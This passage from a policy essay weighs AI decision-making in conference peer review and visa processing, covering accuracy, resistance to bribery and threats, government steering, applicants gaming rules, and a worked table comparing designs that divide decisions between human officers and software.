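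Accuracy is a much stronger argument where a right answer exists. ICLR distinguishes a paper's correctness, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to check, from its significance, which it calls entirely subjective. In mathematics, a computer-checked proof removes most of the work of checking correctness. Most papers have no such proof, but AI can still find errors before the papers reach reviewers. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of ICML authors who used the tool, in which 35.4% of those with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix.

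### Integrity

1. Applicants and authors can bribe, threaten or befriend the people who judge them.
2. Nobody can bribe or threaten software.
3. So software should decide.

South Africa's government uses this argument to justify its automated visa system. Its home affairs minister cites the case of 95 Libyans who colluded with officials to obtain falsified documents and then entered the country (Mawson, 2025, *Home Affairs demos AI visa system to fight corruption*).

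While reviewers were discussing papers for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing site and published the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR immediately began receiving reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, and some reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The organisers restored all scores to their earlier values, froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair. Threats would not have frightened an AI reviewer, but the organisers' response suggests that a conference can also contain the damage without one.

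The usual objection is that automation moves influence to whoever sets the rules. Musgrave's *The Machine Starts* describes a worry that AI review could permanently favour whichever school of thought was dominant when someone wrote the prompts. A government could cut visas for one country by adjusting a threshold.

Governments can steer human decision-makers too. About 38% of the American immigration judges serving in late 2024 were dismissed or resigned over the next two fiscal years. The New York judges whom the administration fired on 1 December 2025 had granted asylum 85.5% of the time on average, according to figures TRAC (2025) supplied to the news site Documented. Of the 130 judges who were active from 2021 to 2026, three-quarters also raised their denial rates, by an average of 33 percentage points.

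So human judges made the change slow and conspicuous, though they didn't prevent it. It took hundreds of departures, and outsiders could follow it judge by judge. An official could change a program's threshold in minutes, and outsiders might see only that refusals had risen. For the integrity argument to succeed, a government would have to publish every rule change and let an independent body inspect the logs.

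Applicants can also influence a program's decisions if they learn its rules. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* shows that cosmetic changes to a paper can raise its AI scores. Visa agents could likewise learn which pattern of bank deposits gets approved and tell their clients to produce it. Mawson quotes a fraud specialist who says fake documents and voices are now often indistinguishable from real ones. Officers fall for forgeries too, but the next officer may catch a trick that would keep working on a program until someone changed the program.

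### Three compromises

A government or conference can divide the work between people and AI in several ways. Software can approve cases and leave every possible refusal to a person. It can decide every case and let people appeal to a human. Or a person and an AI system can judge each case independently, with a third decider settling any disagreement.

In a made-up example, 10,000 people apply for visas and 8,100 of them qualify. The software errs in 5% of cases, refusing 300 qualified people and approving 200 unqualified ones. An officer who judges a file afresh errs in 10% of cases. If an appeal is the only remedy, 40% of wrongly refused applicants and 20% of rightly refused ones file one.

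| Design | Human judgements needed | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 10,000 | 810 | 190 |
| Software alone | 0 | 300 | 200 |
| Software approves, officers decide the rest | 2,000 | 30 | 370 |
| Software decides, officers hear appeals | 460 | 192 | 234 |
| Officer and software judge separately, another officer settles differences | 11,400 | 135 | 55 |

Letting a machine approve cases but only humans refuse them nearly eliminates wrong refusals but allows more wrong approvals. NeurIPS used an equivalent rule in its experiments, accepting a paper if either committee did, unless a fatal flaw was found. The design is best when a wrong refusal does far more harm than a wrong approval. In this example, it beats independent judgements once a wrong refusal counts more than three times as much as a wrong approval, and it needs less than a fifth of the human work.

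Evidence that officers judge the refused files afresh would also favour this design. If they know that the software rejected a file and, as in the earlier example of human review, catch only 40% of the wrong refusals, 180 wrong refusals remain instead of 30. Planted test files would show how many they catch. The design suits a selective conference badly, because people would still have to read most of the papers and every mistaken acceptance would use up scarce attention.

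Letting a machine decide, with appeal to a human, needs the least human work, but it depends on wrongly refused applicants appealing. If all 300 of them did, officers would judge 640 files and leave 30 wrong refusals. That is as few as in the approve-only design, and there would be fewer wrong approvals. The best evidence for this design would be that officers reversed very few refusals in a random sample of those nobody appealed, and that appeals were quick enough to repair the loss from a wrong refusal.

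Independent judgements produce the fewest errors in the table, but only if the officer and the software make different mistakes. If officers also made half of the software's mistakes, perhaps because both reflected the same stereotype, total errors would rise from 190 to about 350. The design also saves no work for a visa office that now has one officer decide each file.

Conferences already use several reviewers per paper, so using AI for some of those judgements could save reviewers a lot of work. Suppose ICLR 2027 gave each of its 60,000 papers one human and one AI judgement, and added a second human judgement when the two differed. If they differed on a third of the papers, the conference would need about 80,000 human judgements instead of more than 230,000 reviews. But each human judgement has to be the reviewer's own, and the ICML survey by Kim and colleagues suggests that banning LLMs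 would not ensure this.

A conference could test the design the way NeurIPS tested its committees, by sending a random tenth of its papers through both the old process and the new one. In 2021, two human committees at NeurIPS disagreed on 23% of papers. If the old and new processes disagreed about that often, it would be hard to argue that the new one had made decisions less consistent for authors. The organisers would still have to check the papers on which the two differed, to see whether the new process repeatedly rejected a particular kind of work.
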